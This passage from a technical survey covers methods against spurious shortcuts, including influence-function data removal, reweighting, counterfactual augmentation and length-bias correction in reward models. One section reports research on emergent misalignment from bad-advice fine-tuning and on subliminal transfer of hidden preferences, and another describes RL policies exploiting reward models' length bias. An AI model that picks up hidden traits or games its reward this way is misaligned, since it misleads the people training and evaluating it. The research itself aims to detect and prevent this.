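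ImageNet is a more realistic test because it has no group labels. The researchers examined seven classes and corrected four. For the results in the table, people sorted the test and validation images into groups, and D3M used the validation groups.

| Class | What separates the groups | ERM | AUTO-D3M | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | Red coat | 22.6% | 39.3% | 52.4% |
| Tench (a fish) | Person in the picture | 78.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
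| Cauliflower | Cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Strawberry | On a plate or not | 35.6% | 50.5% | 51.9% |

Accuracy over all of ImageNet fell by at most 0.3 points. Each class has only 50 test images, so a few images can change these figures considerably.

No method can find every weak group without further assumptions. As Jain and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier has zero accuracy on some group, such as the set of all its errors. AUTO-D3M identifies the main division within each class, so it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few validation examples.

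### Costs and approximation errors

Jain and colleagues used 100 models for TRAK, each trained on half the data. If each model makes the usual number of passes through its half, training them takes about as much compute as 50 ordinary training runs, compared with two for JTT. D3M also computes a gradient for every training and validation example with each model.

A second problem is that the coefficients assume effects add up. Suppose that a model's only parameter is the mean of its training data. If a developer removes a fraction α of the data, the true change in the mean is

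$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

times the change that influence functions predict. With 20% of the data removed, the true change is 25% larger than predicted. In a neural network, effects can also interact. Once D3M has removed many examples that support a shortcut, those that remain may no longer do harm, which could be why its rule removes slightly too many.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well influence functions predict the effect of removing sets of related examples containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions often underestimated the size of the effects, sometimes by a lot. The predictions are therefore good enough for deciding what to remove first, but less useful for deciding when to stop. The tests used logistic regression,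 and Koh and colleagues also constructed cases where the predictions fail.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) describes a corrected influence function estimate that divides by the fraction of data retained, the factor missing from the example of the mean. Both this estimate and a Newton step, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples, were substantially more accurate than plain influence functions, especially for large removals.

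The groups in the validation set determine which failure D3M corrects. If the groups are defined by gender, D3M looks for training examples that harm predictions for one gender, even if the model also relies on glasses or lighting. Like balancing, removal needs some training examples where the shortcut fails.

### Reweighting with influence functions

Influence scores can also set weights. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, combine them with last-layer retraining in a method called GSR. GSR trains a network with ERM on most of the training data and holds out the rest, for example 10%. It then freezes all the layers except the last and learns a new last layer and a weight for each held-out example. It uses half of the validation set, with group labels, as the target for learning the weights, and the other half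 to choose settings.

Each round first fits the last layer to the weighted examples. It then updates the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; w_i - \eta \sum_g \gamma_g\, I_i(g)\Big)$$

Here η is the step size, and $I_i(g)$ estimates how much the loss on group *g* in the target set would rise if example *i* had more weight. The group weights $\gamma_g$ grow with each group's loss, as in Group DRO. The method then rescales the example weights to add up to 1.

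This design avoids several problems with influence functions in deep networks. A last layer with an L2 penalty has a strictly convex loss, so the formula gives the exact effect of a very small change in an example's weight. GSR makes many small changes and recomputes the effects after each one, whereas D3M removes thousands of examples using one set of scores. The Hessian covers only the last layer, so it takes much less computation. The table compares worst-group accuracies. Most of the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers.

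| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
| GSR without the Hessian | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

GSR beats DFR by only 1 point on average, and most of that gain comes from MultiNLI, where full balancing seems to overcorrect. In GSR's best models, the groups had unequal total weights, and examples within the same group had very different weights.

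GSR also tolerates wrong labels. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels but kept the target labels correct, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave most mislabelled minority examples weights near zero. However, GSR lowers average accuracy, and it can overfit if the same data serve as both the target and the validation set.

### Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

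Related estimates can guide how to reweight preference pairs and which ties (pairs of equally good answers) to choose when training reward models. Several studies from 2026 apply attribution to supervised fine-tuning, where the problem is an unwanted behaviour instead of low accuracy on a group.

One such behaviour is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to a separate set of questions were then misaligned, according to another language model acting as judge. The researchers removed 20% of the examples in different ways and retrained:

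- Removing random examples made almost no difference.
- Removing the most influential examples lowered the rate to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential examples raised it to almost 55%.

The scores therefore identify which examples matter most, but filtering by them leaves most of the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on the full dataset. Removing a fifth of the examples has little effect when nearly all of them teach the unwanted behaviour.

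Influence scores also transfer poorly between models. Filtering OLMo's data with other models' scores was generally less effective than filtering it with OLMo's own. On the career and educational advice datasets, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores. Paulo and colleagues found no property of the examples that fully explained their influence, although overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher.

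Ranking training examples by their influence on one test answer often favours those with similar wording, even if they have little to do with the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures influence on a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". On fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were harmful, this separated harmful from benign examples better than standard influence functions did.

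A much faster version, the vector filter, scores each training example by the inner product of *v* and the model's internal activations on that example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the Hessian. The vector filter sometimes failed when the training data were very different from the behaviour being tested, as with wrong answers to maths problems.

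On OASST1, a collection of real conversations for training assistants, the vector filter did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Because the "evil" score was low even without filtering, this is weaker evidence about seriously misaligned models.

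Attribution would be most valuable where a person or classifier can't recognize the harmful examples by reading them, as in subliminal learning. There, a "teacher" model that prefers some animal generates lists of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on these lists picks up the preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on three models with three animals each.

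Results varied widely by animal and model. In Qwen2.5-3B, training on the 30% of number lists with the highest scores produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on the full dataset, while the lowest-scoring lists had little effect. The difference was much smaller for elephants. On OLMo-3-7B, scores for whole lists were nearly useless except for dogs. Masking individual tokens (here, pieces of the number lists) usually worked better than removing whole lists, possibly because the signal is in a few tokens spread across many lists. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain why attribution worked for some combinations of model and animal but not others, and they conclude that filtering whole examples needs checking in each new setting.

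## Adding counterfactual examples to classifier training data

Balancing, reweighting and removal all rely on exceptions already in the training data. If a dataset has few or none, a developer can create them by editing existing examples. A counterfactual example is an edited copy in which one chosen property changes and the rest stays the same as far as possible. Much of the research uses text, where an editor can often change one property by replacing a few words.

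### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a film review is positive or negative, and 80% of the training reviews that mention "horror" are negative. The classifier could then use the word as a shortcut. The table shows two ways to edit one such review.

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A dull horror film with a predictable ending. | Negative |
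| Label-flipping edit | A gripping horror film with a surprising ending. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | A dull romantic film with a predictable ending. | Negative |

Two kinds of edit can stop a review's genre from predicting its label. The label-flipping edit changes the reviewer's opinion, which is the core feature, and keeps the genre. Suppose 100 reviews mention horror, 80 of them negative and 20 positive. Flipping them all adds 80 positive and 20 negative copies, so the word appears in 100 reviews with each label. The label-preserving edit changes only the genre. If every horror review gets a romantic copy and every romantic review gets a horror copy, each label appears equally often with both genres.

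For a label-flipping edit, the editor only has to recognize what makes a review positive or negative. Everything the editor leaves alone then appears with both labels, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. A label-preserving edit requires the developer to name the shortcut, but a simple program can sometimes do the editing. Both kinds of edit can go wrong. For instance, an automatic checker may accept a supposedly label-preserving edit that changed the core feature, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls a false accept.

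Label-preserving edits also make it possible to train for consistency directly. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes a penalty called counterfactual logit pairing, which *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) adds to the usual loss:

$$\sum_{x} \ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{x' \in x_{\text{cf}}} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

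Here $g(x)$ is the model's score before it becomes a probability, $x_{\text{cf}}$ is the set of edited copies of *x*, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the review of the dull horror film scores −4 and its romantic copy scores −1, where a negative score predicts a negative review. Both predictions are correct, with ordinary losses of 0.02 and 0.31, but the penalty is 3λ and keeps pushing the two scores together. The 2018 paper notes that a developer can restrict the edits to avoid pairs that deserve different scores, such as a remark that is insulting about one group but harmless about another.

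### Human-edited reviews and sentence pairs

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to edit IMDb film reviews so that the sentiment label flipped, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This produced 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

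The researchers trained several classifiers, including a linear one that uses word frequencies, a small recurrent network (Bi-LSTM) and BERT. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on original reviews, then on revised reviews.

| Training reviews | Linear | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
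| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% / 76.2% | 88.7% / 79.5% | 93.2% / 93.9% |

Training on revised reviews alone doesn't help because they reverse the original correlations, so a word that went with negative reviews now goes with positive ones. Combining the two sets works because their opposite correlations cancel out. Linear models trained on either set alone gave large weights to "horror" and "romantic", but these words stopped predicting sentiment in the combined data. In the last row, only about 8% of the training reviews are revised, so most of the original correlation remains. This is probably why the Bi-LSTM in that row does worse on revised reviews than the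 one trained on 3,400 evenly mixed reviews.

High accuracy on revised reviews could partly come from learning how the editors write, since BERT could tell original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy. Tests on text from other sources avoid this problem. BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them revised, scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 82.9% on Twitter posts, compared with 80.0% and 79.3% when all 3,400 were originals.

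Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, which has the same task as MultiNLI. The first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. For each of the two other labels, workers revised the premise in one version and the hypothesis in another, so each original pair gained four revised versions. After other workers checked the labels, there were 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

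| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

A Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses labeled 69% of the original test pairs correctly after training on the full SNLI dataset, which means the hypotheses contain shortcuts. When it was trained on the combined original and revised data instead, its accuracy was 44%. Revising the premise gives the same hypothesis different labels, so the hypothesis alone predicts the label much less reliably.

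### Why models use a shortcut they don't need

If a reviewer's opinion fully determines the label, a model should have no use for the genre. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation based on a linear toy model. Some common cause, such as a film's budget, affects both the core feature and the shortcut, but only the core feature affects the label. A model that measures the core feature perfectly gives the shortcut a weight of zero. If the measurement contains noise with variance *s*, and all the other constants in the toy model equal 1, the best weights are

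$$\beta_{\text{core}} = \frac{3}{3+2s}, \qquad \beta_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{s}{3+2s}$$

With *s* = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The shortcut helps because it contains information about the common cause, and so about the part of the core feature that the noise obscures. It helps a network that has learned only a rough representation of opinion for a similar reason. Label-flipping edits set the core feature independently of the common cause, so the shortcut no longer contains information about the label, even when the model measures the core feature badly.

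The researchers tested this explanation by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the words that editors changed correspond to the core feature, noise in those words should make a model rely more on shortcuts and do worse on text from other sources. For a linear classifier, randomizing all the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 points on reviews from Yelp. Randomizing the other words lowered accuracy by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The results for BERT fit the explanation less well, since noise in the other words also lowered its Yelp accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with 31.4 for noise in the edited words.

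### When edited data do not help

Edited sentence pairs have a worse record on new kinds of text. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text, on the 8,300 original and revised pairs. Its accuracy on MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, was no better than after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs, though it was better than after training on the 1,700 originals alone.

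The edited data are also less varied. They contain 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs, because each edit repeats most of an existing sentence. Huang and colleagues argue that if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited data than after training on just the 1,700 originals. The test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation word without changing the correct answer.

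Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute both findings to the narrowness of the edits. In one example, the premise is "The lady is standing next to her two children who are eating a pizza" and the hypothesis is that the two children near her are eating something. An editor can produce a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word, including "two", then appears once with each label, so a simple model trained on this pair would give "two" a weight of zero, even though changing it to "three" would also produce a contradiction. Label-flipping edits therefore remove the correlation between the label and any core feature the editor leaves unchanged, just as they do for a shortcut.

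Joshi and He proved that, in a linear toy model with two sets of core features, editing only one set can be worse than making no edits. When the noise is equal and the core and spurious signals are equally strong, this happens whenever the edited set accounts for less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by squared length. This includes the case where the signal is split equally between the two sets.

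They then sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on separate sets of 1,400 examples, each half originals and half edits of a single type. The table shows accuracy on each type of edit, with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs as the baseline.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
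| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negations by 14. Training on phrase replacements transferred best to other types of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with the others. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit in the same number of examples.

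The edits helped on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. They also helped weaker models more. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with edited data and 59.7% with the same number of ordinary pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. A better pretrained model can learn more from the rare but varied examples in ordinary data.

The human editors also strengthened an existing shortcut, the use of negation words as a cue for contradiction. Contradiction was already the most common label among original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and its share was even higher among the edited pairs. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% without. This supports a suspicion Huang and colleagues had raised about their own negation result.

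### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the goal behind label-preserving edits. Let *Z* be a property that should not affect predictions, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z′*,

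$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

Training on good edits enforces invariance directly, but some properties are hard to edit. For example, no simple rule can reverse the sentiment of an arbitrary document. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that an invariant model must show on unedited data. Which pattern applies depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

Suppose the label is the star rating of a film and *Z* is its genre. The reviewer's rating comes first and shapes the text. If 70% of romance reviews and 30% of horror reviews are positive, a perfect classifier will predict "positive" more often for romance, as it should. An invariant model's predictions must be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating. If there were equally many reviews of each genre, a model forced to predict "positive" at the same rate for both would get at least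 20% of the reviews wrong.

Now suppose the label is whether readers found a product review helpful, and *Z* is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Perhaps people who buy books write happier reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. Positive reviews may then get many votes with less helpful content than negative reviews need. Among reviews with many votes, a model that judges only the content would therefore give the negative ones higher scores on average. In this case, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of sentiment across all reviews, but need not be among reviews with the same label. If the link between sentiment and helpfulness instead comes from data selection, the condition is again independence among reviews with the same label, provided the link is purely spurious.

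The researchers turned each condition into a training penalty on the distance between the model's predictions for different values of *Z*. The penalties require labels for *Z* but no edited examples. In a test on Amazon reviews, the label was the rating, and markers attached to "the" and "a" served as an artificial shortcut. After training with the correct penalty, switching the markers changed 1.4% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the wrong penalty. In another test where the label causes the text, the model was more sensitive to changes in sentiment with the wrong penalty than with no penalty. Only the correct penalty improved worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI.

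These penalties are weaker than training on edits, because a model can satisfy either independence condition without being counterfactually invariant. Invariance can also remove useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a model invariant to sentiment has to ignore any detail that the enthusiasm produced.

### From human edits to language models

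In 2020, Kaushik and colleagues flipped the sentiment of reviews with four automatic methods, all of which worked less well than human editing. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was between 61.8% and 78.4% when trained with the automatic edits, compared with 83.3% for human edits and 80.0% for the same number of unedited reviews. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) had more success by replacing words that carry the core feature with their antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes, which gave more varied text and beat human edits in some settings.

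More recent methods target particular shortcuts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases most strongly associated with one label. A language model then rewrites the premises of pairs containing these phrases so that a different label applies, and each phrase then appears with more than one label.

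### Testing suspected shortcuts with edits

A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use label-preserving edits to find out. UNMASK has four main steps:

1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the training data.
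3. For patterns where the classifier seems to overpredict the associated label, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. If the edits lower the classifier's average probability for the associated label by a significant amount, UNMASK counts the pattern as a shortcut. The programs then sort the training data into groups for methods such as DFR.

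The edits thus serve as a test and never enter the training data. On MultiNLI, UNMASK found ten patterns, including word overlap and negation. Testing with the edits confirmed nine as shortcuts for BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised the odds of the associated label tenfold in the data, but neither model relied on it. On two sentiment datasets, the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could check. This is the right result because words such as "excellent" express the core feature.

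On CivilComments, refitting BERT's last layer with the automatically found groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar 70.1% with human group labels. Groups based on single-word statistics, filtered by the same tests, gave 68.2%. UNMASK recovered six of the eight demographic identities without identity labels, but missed "male" and "female".

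DFR did not help on the sentence pairs. The method that worked best there trains a small model to learn the shortcuts so that the main model doesn't learn them, and gives extra weight to examples from rare groups. On HANS, a test set where relying on word overlap often gives the wrong answer, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, although results varied by more than 4 points between runs. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4 points.

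In a human check, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label. But UNMASK often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured effect may exceed that of any single pattern. It also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or writing style.

### Averaging predictions over edits

Label-preserving edits can also correct a model without retraining it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each new input so that the shortcut takes every possible value in turn, run the model on each version, and average the results:

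$$f_w(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x, s))$$

Here $\tau(x,s)$ is the input with the shortcut set to $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. If the weights don't depend on the shortcut's original value, the result doesn't either.

Suppose a model classifies biographies as attorney or paralegal, and in its training data 95% of the attorneys are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. For one biography, the job details alone would justify a 62% probability of "attorney". A model that has learned the correlation gives 97% for a version about a man and 8% for a version about a woman. The plain average of the two predictions is 52%, which is too close to 50%, but biographies with stronger evidence for "attorney" still get higher averages. To recover 62%, each prediction must be weighted by the probability of that gender given the job details, here 0.61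 for a man and 0.39 for a woman. Model-weighted averaging estimates these weights from the probability that a language model gives to each version of the text.

Matton and colleagues tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on this task and on grading solutions to maths problems. In the maths task, the shortcut was a sentence giving the user's opinion of whether the solution was correct. They fine-tuned the models on data with a 95% correlation between the shortcut and the label, and reversed the correlation in the test data. They also tested the models without fine-tuning. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. "Full text" means that the models were fine-tuned to predict both the input and the label, and "label only" means just the label.

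| Method | Maths, full text | Occupation, full text | Maths, label only | Occupation, label only | Maths, no fine-tuning | Occupation, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Plain average | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Model-weighted average | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Automatic choice of the two | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
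| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 | – | – |

Without correction, the fine-tuned models did far worse than guessing because they followed the shortcut. Averaging removed most of this effect and matched or nearly matched balanced fine-tuning on the occupation task. On maths, averaging beat balanced fine-tuning in the full-text setting, but only because balanced fine-tuning did unusually badly there. With label-only training, balanced fine-tuning led by more than 0.1. Model weighting also did worse with label-only training, probably because the model had not learned how common each kind of text was in the training data.

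Averaging suits a developer who cannot retrain a model or has no labelled data. But every prediction requires a separate run of the model for each value of the shortcut, and sometimes a second language model to write the edits. The researchers used Claude Opus to change the gender in the biographies, while a simple rule was enough to swap the opinions in the maths task. In both cases, they knew the shortcut and all its values in advance.

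## Reweighting preference data for reward models

Developers can also balance or reweight the preference pairs used to train a reward model. If the shortcut is to favor longer answers, the exceptions are the pairs in which the judge preferred the shorter answer.

### How length bias enters a reward model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three open datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write a better reply and a worse one. The last row of the table shows how strongly reward correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt.

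| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The reward model's scores correlated strongly with length even though the preference data favored longer answers only slightly. Part of the reason may be that a correlation measures how consistently reward rises with length, not how steeply. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that used only which WebGPT answer was longer would score the longer one higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. That difference is small, but if the model has learned little else, length still explains most of the variation in its scores.

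Other results from Singhal and colleagues fit this explanation. The reward models gave nearly equal scores to both answers in most training pairs. Where they were confident, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when that was wrong. Retraining on only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the total, reduced the correlation to 0.31 on Stack but only to 0.67 on WebGPT, so a few easy pairs cannot be the whole cause.

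Reinforcement learning then exploits the link between length and reward. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the policy trained with the real reward model (58%). The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers.

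### Groups for preference pairs

Answers in preference data can be grouped like the images in Waterbirds, by whether they are better (meaning the judge preferred them) and whether they are longer. The table shows how many answers fall into each group per 1,000 RLCD pairs, ignoring pairs of equal length.

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 631 | 369 |
| Shorter answer | 369 | 631 |

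There are only two kinds of pairs, those in which the longer answer is better and those in which the shorter one is. Of the 1,000 pairs, the longer answer won in 631. A developer can discard 262 of these, or keep them all and give each of the other 369 pairs a weight of 1.71. In both cases, knowing which answer is longer then doesn't help to predict which is better. Discarding pairs, or subsampling, keeps 738 of the 1,000, a far larger share than in Waterbirds.

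This split ignores how much longer an answer is. If preferred answers are typically either 200 tokens longer or 10 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, a large difference in length still predicts that the longer answer is preferred. Singhal and colleagues therefore balanced the data separately for each 10-token range of length difference. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer in 100 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 60, they discard 40 of the 100.

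Balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD, possibly because the RLCD model had learned to reward other properties that make answers longer, such as detail. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets, and on WebGPT it was only 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some of this loss is expected if the test pairs have the same imbalance as the training pairs, because ignoring length then discards a useful cue.

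The effect on policies also varied. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens compared with 203) and won 57% of comparisons with the policy trained on unbalanced data. On RLCD, it won only 44%.

The later *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines length-balanced sampling with a length penalty in the reward model's loss. Length is easy to measure, but Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* that labels for spurious attributes of preference data are often hard to get. Their method, PRISM, penalizes correlations between the reward and several features at once, such as length and tone, instead of weighting groups. Simple rules or a language model can score these features.

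### Measuring reliance on style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates style from correctness. It has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt, sorted into three levels of difficulty.

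| Correct answer | Incorrect answer: short | Incorrect answer: detailed | Incorrect answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that always favoured the richer style would score 100% on Easy, chance on Normal and 0% on Hard, while one that ignored style would score about the same on all three. Accuracy on Hard therefore corresponds to accuracy on the minority groups in Waterbirds.

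In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. With "entanglement" in place of "superposition", the statement was wrong but scored 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong statement scored 4.66.

The model with the best average in 2024 scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. A few models had the opposite bias, including one that scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. More recently, a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, trained on tens of millions of preference pairs, reached 93.5% on Hard.

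Reward models with higher Hard accuracy on general-knowledge prompts also seem to produce policies that depend less on style. This pattern appeared among four reward models trained on different datasets, which are too few to establish a trend.

### Patterning

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used RM-Bench to choose a weight for every training pair. Their method, patterning, has five steps:

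1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training with random noise and a pull towards the original parameters, and save 400 slightly different versions of the model.
3. Record each version's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits.
4. Estimate how extra weight on each training pair would change the three benchmark losses.
5. Choose a desired change in those losses, calculate the weights that should produce it, and train a new model with them.

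The estimate in step 4 is a covariance across the saved versions:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on split *i*, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair *j*, and *L* is the average training loss. If versions with an unusually low loss on one pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard, the covariance is positive and χ is negative, so extra weight on that pair should lower the Hard loss. Influence functions estimate the same kind of effect but need the inverse Hessian.

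Step 5 reverses the calculation. The weight of pair *j* is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\chi_j^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}\,d\mu$$

where $\chi_j$ lists the pair's effects on the three losses, $d\mu$ is the desired change, and α sets the strength. The inverse matrix accounts for overlap between the splits, since a pair that helps on one often helps on another. With 74,508 training pairs and only three losses, many sets of weights would produce the same estimated change. The formula gives the set that stays closest to 1.

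Wang and colleagues started from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B and set the desired change to (2, −1, −2), which means a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. They chose a higher Easy loss because a model that stops using style loses an advantage on those comparisons. The average weight was 1.05 for pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset written to counter style bias, and 0.97 for all pairs. About 5% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value, so patterning also relabels some of the data.

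The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
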